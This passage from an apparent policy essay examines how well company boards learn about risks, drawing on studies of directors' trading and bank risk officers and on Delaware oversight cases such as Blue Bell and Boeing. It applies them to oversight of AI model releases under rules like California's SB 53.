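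Where managers were hard to remove, however, the forecasts became less precise and somewhat less frequent after the board became more independent. Armstrong and colleagues identified these managers by how many shares insiders owned and how many of the independent directors had joined under the current chief executive. Other measures of transparency showed no such difference, so the evidence is limited. But of the companies studied, these most resemble a developer whose founders can't be voted out, and the results for them point towards less openness.

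### What directors' own trades reveal

Executives who want to mislead their directors may be able to keep them uninformed. *What Do Independent Directors Know?* (Ravina and Sapienza, 2009) checks whether this happens by comparing how much executives and directors make from trading their own company's shares, which they have to report in the United States. If directors know much less than executives, their trades should make much less money.

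The published study by Ravina and Sapienza covers 527,999 trades at 10,654 companies between 1986 and 2003. After executives bought shares, the price rose by 12.1 percentage points more than the market over the next 180 trading days. Independent directors' purchases did only 2.1 points worse than executives' purchases. Directors on the audit committee earned about 1.9 points more than other independent directors, which suggests that they learn from committee work.

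Directors also seemed to know or guess when a company was in trouble. Most of their sales did no better than the market, probably because people often sell shares for reasons unrelated to the company. But they did beat the market when they sold before sharp falls in the share price, or around the time that a company corrected its published accounts. We can't tell from the trades whether these directors also raised the problem with the board.

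Directors' trades are stronger evidence of what they know than anything they say in interviews, because the directors risked their own money. But only about half of the independent directors traded in a given year, and the others may have known less. Those who knew most may have avoided trading for fear of breaking insider trading law. Directors could also have profited by copying executives' trades without understanding the reasons for them.

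The gap between executives and directors was widest at companies whose shareholders had the fewest rights. Executives there beat the market by 21 per cent, and independent directors earned less. The gap disappeared at the companies with the strongest shareholder rights. Ravina and Sapienza take this to mean that well-governed companies keep their directors better informed. But executives at those companies hardly beat the market either, so perhaps there was less inside information to use.

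A share trade also depends on a general sense of whether the company will do well. A director of Heron's developer could pick up that sense from a few lunches with executives and buy shares at the right time, without having heard that the safety filter had failed in three languages. So Ravina and Sapienza's findings count against the claim that outside directors know almost nothing, but they don't show that directors know the details a release depends on.

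### Financial experts and risk officers at banks

Banks are the closest comparison to AI developers, because a bank can look healthy for years and then suffer a very large loss. Two studies of American banks around the 2008 crisis seem at first to conflict on whether more expertise makes a bank safer.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at large bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive whose pay was high compared with the chief executive's, and if the board's risk committee had experienced members and met often. Banks that had scored well before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares lost less on their worst days.

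*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) compared banks by how many of their independent directors were financial experts. Banks with more of these experts took more risk and performed slightly better before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, but performed much worse during it. The study found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked these experts to approve whatever the executives proposed.

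Both results can be true because knowledge makes directors better at pursuing whatever goal they have. For example, an investment might earn a bank 10 in nine years out of ten and lose 150 in the tenth, an average loss of 6 a year. But if the shareholders have only 40 in the bank, they can lose at most 40 and other people bear the rest, so the shareholders gain an average of 5 a year. A director who doesn't understand the investment might refuse it out of caution, while an expert who works for the shareholders would see that they gain from it.

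By contrast, a chief risk officer's standing in the company depends on preventing large losses, and a high salary and regular hearings from the board make the officer harder to ignore. A bank could therefore have expert directors who favour more risk, a risk officer who limits it, or both.

Neither study proves that the directors or the risk officers caused these differences. Cautious banks may be more likely to build strong risk departments, and banks that plan to trade complicated products may look for directors who understand them. A study that only counted AI experts on boards would have the same problem, because companies that plan to invest heavily in AI have the most reason to appoint them. Both studies also cover many banks but only one crisis, and a risk department that was good at avoiding bad mortgages might have missed a different danger.

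Still, the comparison suggests that AI developers shouldn't expect releases to become safer just because technical experts sit on the board. An expert who wants the company to win a race could help it take risks more skilfully. The SSC's technical experts differ from a bank's expert directors because the committee belongs to a nonprofit and doesn't work for shareholders. At a developer whose directors do work for shareholders, a well-paid head of safety with direct access to the board might do more good than another machine-learning expert on the board.

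### Rare disasters and controlling founders

Most of these studies judge a board by profits or share prices, which may be the wrong measures when a release could hurt people outside the company. If a board prevented an accident by refusing to release a dangerous model, these measures would show the lost sales but not the harm avoided. A board that approved the same model and by luck had no accident would appear to have done better.

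Counting accidents instead would take far too long. If six AI developers have weak boards and each has a 1 per cent chance of a disaster every year, there is a 55 per cent chance that none of them will have one in ten years. If six other developers have strong boards that halve the annual risk, that chance is 74 per cent. The most likely result is that both groups have clean records, despite the difference in risk. Waiting for enough disasters to tell the groups apart would defeat the purpose of preventing them.

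The studies are also mostly about companies whose shareholders can replace the directors, at least in principle. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, Elon Musk at xAI and Anthropic's founders have much more secure control than most of the managers in these samples. Armstrong and colleagues' result about managers who are hard to remove and Ravina and Sapienza's result about weak shareholder rights both suggest that outside directors learn less in such companies. A founder who holds most of the votes is even more secure than a manager protected by takeover defences, who can still lose a shareholder vote, so the problem at a founder-controlled developer could be worse than either study suggests.

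It could also be milder, since founders usually have much of their own money in the company, and some may want an honest second opinion. At Anthropic, a separate trust elects most of the directors, and OpenAI has a nonprofit parent. None of the studies includes enough companies with either arrangement to show how much difference it makes.

### A study of AI developers

A useful study of AI developers would have to measure the quality of decisions instead of waiting for accidents. Researchers could write realistic board papers about models that are already public, and leave out or disguise one important fact in each, such as a test that crashed or a safeguard that nobody had tried. Real directors would then decide whether to release the model. Some would get only the usual summary. Others would also get the test logs and an independent adviser, or a private meeting with the head of testing.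 Researchers would assign directors to these groups at random, so that the careful ones didn't all end up in one group.

If directors with only the summary noticed the problem 20 per cent of the time and those with an adviser 50 per cent, about 40 decisions in each group would normally be enough to detect the difference. No developer makes that many major releases in a year, but a dozen boards could work through 80 practice cases in a few afternoons.

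The results would help to decide between the four views of boards. If most directors asked the right question with only the summary, separating management from control would look sufficient. If they did badly with the summary but well with an adviser, an adviser could apparently supply the knowledge they lacked. If they did badly even with an adviser, that would support the view that their power is hollow.

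Practice cases can't test bargaining power, because nobody has a reason to threaten to resign over a hypothetical release. To test it, researchers would need confidential records of real decisions, like those Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach had. They would compare what staff knew before each release with what reached the directors, and the executives' first plan with what the company finally did. If directors had read about a serious problem, objected to it and then approved the release unchanged, that would be evidence that a lack of knowledge wasn't the problem.

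Developers could make this second study more reliable by introducing changes at different times. If one gave its safety committee an internal auditor in January and another did in July, researchers could compare the two in the months between. Developers with the least to hide would probably be the most willing to open their records, so a regulator might have to require the others to take part.

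## Whether legal duties make directors inform themselves

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts let shareholders sue directors who make no effort to find out what their company is doing. This should give directors a personal reason to ask about a release, even if they have no technical training and would rather trust the chief executive. The strength of that reason depends on how much effort judges require, which they have had to decide in cases about contaminated ice cream and crashed aircraft.

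### The duty to be informed

Under Delaware's business judgment rule, judges presume that directors informed themselves before a decision, acted in good faith and honestly believed the decision was good for the company. Unless a shareholder can disprove one of these, the court won't ask whether the decision was wise. If a board carefully studied the safety tests of a hypothetical model, Heron, and approved a release that ended badly, the directors would win a shareholder lawsuit over it.

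In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, grossly negligent for approving its sale without studying it properly. Gross negligence is carelessness that goes far beyond an ordinary mistake. The board made the decision in a two-hour meeting, relying on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, who had suggested the price himself. The directors hadn't read the merger agreement or asked how he had arrived at the price. The court ruled against them even though they had long business experience and the price was nearly 50% above the market price.

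Directors who approved Heron after a 20-minute talk would probably not have to pay damages for carelessness. In 1986, Delaware's legislature let companies exempt their directors from such damages, and most large companies have done so. The exemption doesn't cover disloyalty or bad faith, so shareholders who want damages from an uninformed board now usually have to prove one of those.

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law also protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and committees. They can rely on outside experts too, if the company chose them with reasonable care and the subject is within their expertise. Trans Union's directors couldn't use this defence, because they had relied blindly on a chief executive who hadn't studied the price either. Heron's directors could safely rely on the head of testing's report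 about the filter, but a sales manager's assurance that it works would protect them much less. The rule is sensible, since directors can't repeat every test themselves, but it gives them little reason to look for what an expert's report leaves out.

### The oversight duty

A 1996 case deals with problems that nobody has put in front of the board. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to have a reporting system that brings them important information in time. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court made this part of the duty of loyalty, so a company can't exempt its directors from it. Directors can break the oversight duty in two ways:

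- They set up no reporting system at all.
- They have a system but consciously fail to watch it, or ignore its warnings.

Shareholders rarely succeed with either claim. Strine (2019) recalls in *Marchand v. Barnhill* that Allen himself called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. Shareholders must show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty, not just that they were careless. In *Stone v. Ritter*, a bank had paid $50 million after its employees failed to follow a law against money laundering, but its directors won because they had a compliance program and received regular reports on it.

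The procedure is also difficult. The shareholder sues on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Since the board normally decides whether the company sues anyone, the shareholder must first show that too many directors couldn't make that decision impartially. The shareholder has to find specific facts to show this before the court lets them question witnesses or demand emails. Most of these facts come from board minutes and other records that Delaware companies must show to shareholders with a good reason to see them.

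Executives also owe a duty of oversight. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for company law, held that officers must watch their own part of the business and report serious warnings upwards. An AI developer's head of testing who hid a dangerous result from the board could therefore face a claim, but shareholders would again have to prove bad faith.

### Blue Bell's ice cream

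Blue Bell Creameries made almost nothing but ice cream, so it depended on customers trusting that its ice cream was safe. From 2009, inspectors repeatedly found faults in its plants, such as condensation dripping into cartons. Five tests in 2013 and ten in 2014 were positive for listeria, a bacterium that can kill. Managers received the results, but according to the shareholder who later sued, the directors never did. The minutes of their 2014 meetings mention sanitation only once, when the head of operations told them an outside audit had gone well.

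On 13 February 2015, Texas officials told Blue Bell that they had found listeria in its samples too. The board met six days later but didn't discuss it. The directors first heard about the problem on 25 February, after a limited recall, and left the response to management. A month later they passed a resolution supporting the chief executive, Paul Kruse, and the staff. The company recalled all its products in April. Eight people had fallen ill, and three of them died.

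The Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholder's case. Blue Bell had safety manuals, outside audits and government inspections, so the judge thought the shareholder's real complaint was that these controls had worked badly. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the dismissal in 2019. Strine, then its chief justice, wrote that the manuals and inspections showed only that management followed certain rules. The board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring management to report on it. The court inferred from this that the directors had made no effort to learn about the most important risk in their business.

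The court inferred this rather than finding it as fact, because at this stage a court has to read the alleged facts in the shareholder's favour. The ruling let the shareholder gather evidence, but the parties settled for $60 million in 2020, so no court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

Even when fully informed, Blue Bell's board had trouble standing up to Kruse. In February 2016 it voted to split the jobs of chairman and chief executive, both of which he held. When he threatened to resign as chief executive, the board voted to give him both jobs back, with only two directors opposed. The law can require directors to keep informed about risks like listeria, but it doesn't give them bargaining power against an executive they are afraid to lose.

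### Boeing's two cases

Boeing's directors had a similar gap in their oversight of a much more dangerous product. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board didn't discuss safety regularly, and that no rule required management to report on it. Directors heard what executives chose to tell them, which was mostly good news. The board held its first call about the October crash more than three weeks afterward, and attendance was optional.

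The claim against the directors survived in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). According to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* (2021), the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach: that the board had no reporting system for safety, and that it didn't respond properly to warnings, including press reports about the crashes. The court was again ruling on the complaint, before any trial. Two months later the parties agreed to a settlement in which the directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million.

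In the settlement, Boeing also agreed to have an independent Aerospace Safety Committee, regular safety reports to the board and at least three directors with relevant expertise, and to keep the roles of chair and chief executive separate. Few companies have had to change so much about how their boards are informed, and another accident soon tested these changes.

On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts to make a repair and hadn't put them back. Nobody had inspected the work or recorded the bolts' removal. Shareholders sued again, but the judge who had let the first case go ahead dismissed this one on 13 August 2026 (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*).

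This time, the shareholders' own documents described an attentive board. The directors had discussed safety at every meeting, and the new committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The committee was supposed to hear of serious incidents within about 24 hours. It received figures on defective parts, repairs and debris left inside aircraft. It also read that managers hid debris to see whether inspectors found it, which is much like planting attack requests to test Heron's filter.

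| | Blue Bell, to 2015 | Boeing, to 2019 | Boeing, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee on product safety | None | None | Met at least 23 times |
| Regular safety reports to directors | None | None | At every board meeting |
| Harm | Three deaths | 346 deaths | Eight minor injuries |
| Claim against directors | Survived in 2019 | Survived in 2021 | Dismissed in 2026 |
| Settlement | $60 million | $237.5 million | None |

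*The first two columns show what shareholders alleged. No trial tested it.*

Lawyers disagreed about how much the Blue Bell ruling had changed. Foley & Lardner's *Expansive Interpretation of Caremark Creates Challenges for Private Company Boards* treated it as widening directors' duty, while Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) saw no "sea change". Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas's *Boeing* (2021) described a series of product-safety cases in which independent directors faced possible personal liability. The 2026 dismissal suggests that the duty is still narrow. Directors who set up a serious reporting system are fairly safe from liability, even if the system misses the problem that causes an accident.

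### What would be enough for a release

An AI developer's board could probably meet the first part of the duty fairly easily. It would need a committee responsible for model safety, a regular time to discuss it, and a rule requiring executives to report safety results, including bad ones. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and the briefings it has been promised look sufficient. A board that heard about models only when the chief executive brought them up would be more like Blue Bell's.

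The duty may apply more strongly to some developers than to others. Strine stressed that Blue Bell made a single product. Anthropic sells little besides its models, so a court would easily see their safety as central to its business. A shareholder of Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, would have a harder time arguing that model safety is central to Alphabet's business.

The courts don't judge how good the reporting is. If the committee received a slide every quarter that read "Cyber tests: 41%. Threshold: 50%. Not crossed", it would have a reporting system, even if the slide didn't disclose that the model had never properly attempted 20 tasks. A director who asked about those tasks would be doing more than the law requires.

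It is harder to say when a report obliges directors to act. In the second Boeing case, the shareholders filled 95 pages with warnings that the board had supposedly ignored. Zurn rejected them for three main reasons, each of which would matter for a release:

- **The warning has to be serious.** It must show that the company is breaking the law or heading for disaster, so clearly that ignoring it implies bad faith. If Heron's directors read that the filter misses 24 per cent of attacks and that staff are working on it, they have probably seen an ordinary risk under management.
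- **The directors have to see it.** Boeing's board knew that the aviation regulator had sent the company formal notices, but the shareholders couldn't show that it knew what they were about. An email between two of Heron's engineers wouldn't count either.
- **It has to resemble what later goes wrong.** Reports about Heron's cyber filter wouldn't make directors liable for a biological attack.

Boeing's directors had read that workers were still certifying steps incorrectly, that the problem had stayed steady from 2021 to 2023, and that management's efforts hadn't produced a meaningful improvement. In the Boeing ruling, Zurn considered this still a risk that management was working on. An AI developer's directors could probably watch a safety figure fail to improve for three years without breaching this duty, as long as each report described a new plan.

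### Risks to outsiders that break no law

Delaware's courts distinguish legal risk from business risk. Directors may not let the company knowingly break the law, but they have wide freedom to decide which lawful risks it should take. Zurn quotes a 2022 decision that found no Delaware case imposing oversight liability only for failing to monitor business risk, though the judge could imagine liability in an extreme case.

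Suppose again that Heron would earn the company 10, cause outsiders 50 in harm, and cost the company only 4 in compensation. If the release breaks no law, the oversight duty probably doesn't apply to this decision, because the company gains 6 overall and suffers no disaster itself. The duty might apply to a release that could kill thousands of people, because an accident on that scale would probably destroy the company too.

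Some scholars want the duty of oversight to demand more than it does, and Strine counts John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon among them, citing their *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (2014). Armour and Gordon wrote about large banks, whose collapse damages the rest of the economy. Most shareholders own many companies, so they lose on their other investments when a bank fails, and they would want its directors to be more careful than they would be if they considered only the bank's own share price. The argument carries over to AI quite well. A pension fund that owns Anthropic's shares also owns companies that an attacker might use a model against. But the shareholders' interest in caution protects outsiders only to the extent that shareholders suffer with them, and Anthropic's founders, whose wealth is mostly in one company, don't have the same reason to be careful.

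Stephen Bainbridge is more cautious in *Caremark and Enterprise Risk Management* (2009). He sees no difference in principle between failing to watch for lawbreaking and failing to watch for other large risks. But companies make money by taking risks, so he worries that judges who punish bad risk management will end up judging business decisions with hindsight. This is a good objection to suing directors because a release went wrong. It is weaker against a narrower rule that directors must find out how large a risk is before they accept it, since a judge could enforce that rule without deciding whether the release was wise.

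Developers that are public benefit corporations are already subject to something close to such a rule. Delaware law protects how their directors balance profit against other people's interests if the decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not completely unreasonable. A director who approved Heron without asking about harm to outsiders might lose that protection. The people harmed can't sue under this rule, but shareholders of a listed company can if together they hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million worth would be about 24,100 shares. The shareholders could ask a court for an order, but directors without a conflict of interest would normally not have to pay damages.

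### Rules written for AI developers

California's SB 53 turns part of this business risk into legal risk. Since January 2026, a large developer has had to comply with the safety framework it publishes. If Heron's developer promises to test every filter before release and the directors then read that staff skipped the test, they have learned of a probable violation of California law, which is much closer to what Delaware's judges call a red flag. A developer can reduce this legal risk by promising less, and many of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied were already vague.

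SB 53 also requires large developers to let employees who work on catastrophic risks report serious dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though it need not share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses. This gives staff a way to reach the board that doesn't depend on the chief executive's goodwill. It would have helped OpenAI's directors before 2023, when they had to wait for executives to confide in them.

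With quarterly reports, however, a concern about a model could reach the directors after its launch. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only seven weeks after it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The rule also covers only the developer's own directors. The SSC's chair sits only on the Foundation's board, so he might see the reports only because he can attend the business's board meetings.

California's SB 53 doesn't require a board to approve releases or have a safety committee. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach and doesn't require board approval either. It requires developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. A short deadline could help directors indirectly, because the developer has to write up the incident while the facts are fresh, and the board can ask for a copy.

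Illinois' SB 315 adds audits from 2028. Directors will learn more from these audits if they receive the full report and can question the auditor without executives present. An audit that checked whether staff had followed the framework would also fill the gap that Mowshowitz saw in OpenAI's four embedded assessments.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says the most about boards. Its chapter on safety and security, published in July 2025, has developers divide responsibility for severe risks into four parts:

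1. A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages the risks.
2. Named executives are responsible for the risks from particular models.
3. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work and doesn't also run research or product development.
4. Someone such as the head of internal audit checks whether it all works and gives the overseers assurance.

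Developers are also supposed to give these people enough staff, money and access to information. This is close to Fama and Jensen's separation of management from control, combined with the internal audit Schuett recommends. It would put an AI developer's board in a much better position than Blue Bell's. But the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. It also lets the committee oversee the process without approving any release. The White House Accord has the same gap, but the attorneys general's conditions for OpenAI let a committee halt a release.

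### Paperwork or knowledge

Critics object that liability mostly leads boards to produce documents. The advice that followed the court cases supports this objection. *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) described the ruling as a reminder to oversee safety, but called the need to document this oversight in a form that shareholders could later inspect "perhaps even more important for litigation purposes." Richards, Layton & Finger (2020), a law firm that had represented two of the Blue Bell defendants, also concluded that boards should document their deliberations adequately.

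Kimberly Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that courts reward companies for having compliance programs, although there is little evidence that the programs reduce misconduct. This gives companies a reason to buy the cheapest program that will satisfy a court. An AI developer might, for example, send directors a thick pack of safety papers the night before each board meeting, leaving them little time to read it.

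The threat to a director's own money is also small. Suppose a director thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of an accident and a 25 per cent chance that a lawsuit would then survive. If insurance would leave her $100,000 to pay, her expected loss is $500, which is hardly enough to make her spend a weekend reading test logs. Years of litigation and bad publicity might worry her more.

The door plug accident is the critics' best example. The directors had a committee, experts and hundreds of figures, and still didn't know that workers were removing parts without recording it. People on the factory floor knew, but the information never appeared in a report. This is the problem that Jensen and Meckling described, and more reports of the same kind wouldn't have solved it.

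The reporting seems to have changed how Boeing's board behaved. In 2015, Blue Bell's directors learned of deadly bacteria in their product and left the response to management. In January 2024, Boeing's safety committee met within a day of the accident and twice more in the following week. Less than two weeks after the accident, it carried out its planned inspection of the factory that had built the aircraft. Directors who already knew the safety staff and the terms they used could respond much faster. The new system may also have prevented accidents, but court cases can't show this because shareholders sue only after something has gone wrong.

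Zurn's decision also removes one reason to keep directors ignorant. If judges treated every worrying figure as a red flag, lawyers would tell boards to ask for fewer figures. Zurn refused to treat the volume of Boeing's reporting as evidence of disloyalty, and quoted the defendants' point that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". A safety committee can therefore ask for the full list of an AI model's failed tests with little fear that the list will later be used to sue the committee's members.

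Researchers could find out who is right by measuring how long bad news takes to reach directors. At Blue Bell it took about two years from the first positive tests of 2013. With access to confidential records, they could compare this delay before and after the 2019 ruling, at companies that depend on the safety of one product and at companies that don't. If the first group's board papers grew longer but bad news arrived no sooner and directors asked no more questions, the ruling would have produced only paperwork. For AI developers, SB 53 should already be creating some of the necessary records. A regulator could ask when an employee reported each serious concern and when a director first read it, then count the models the company released in between.
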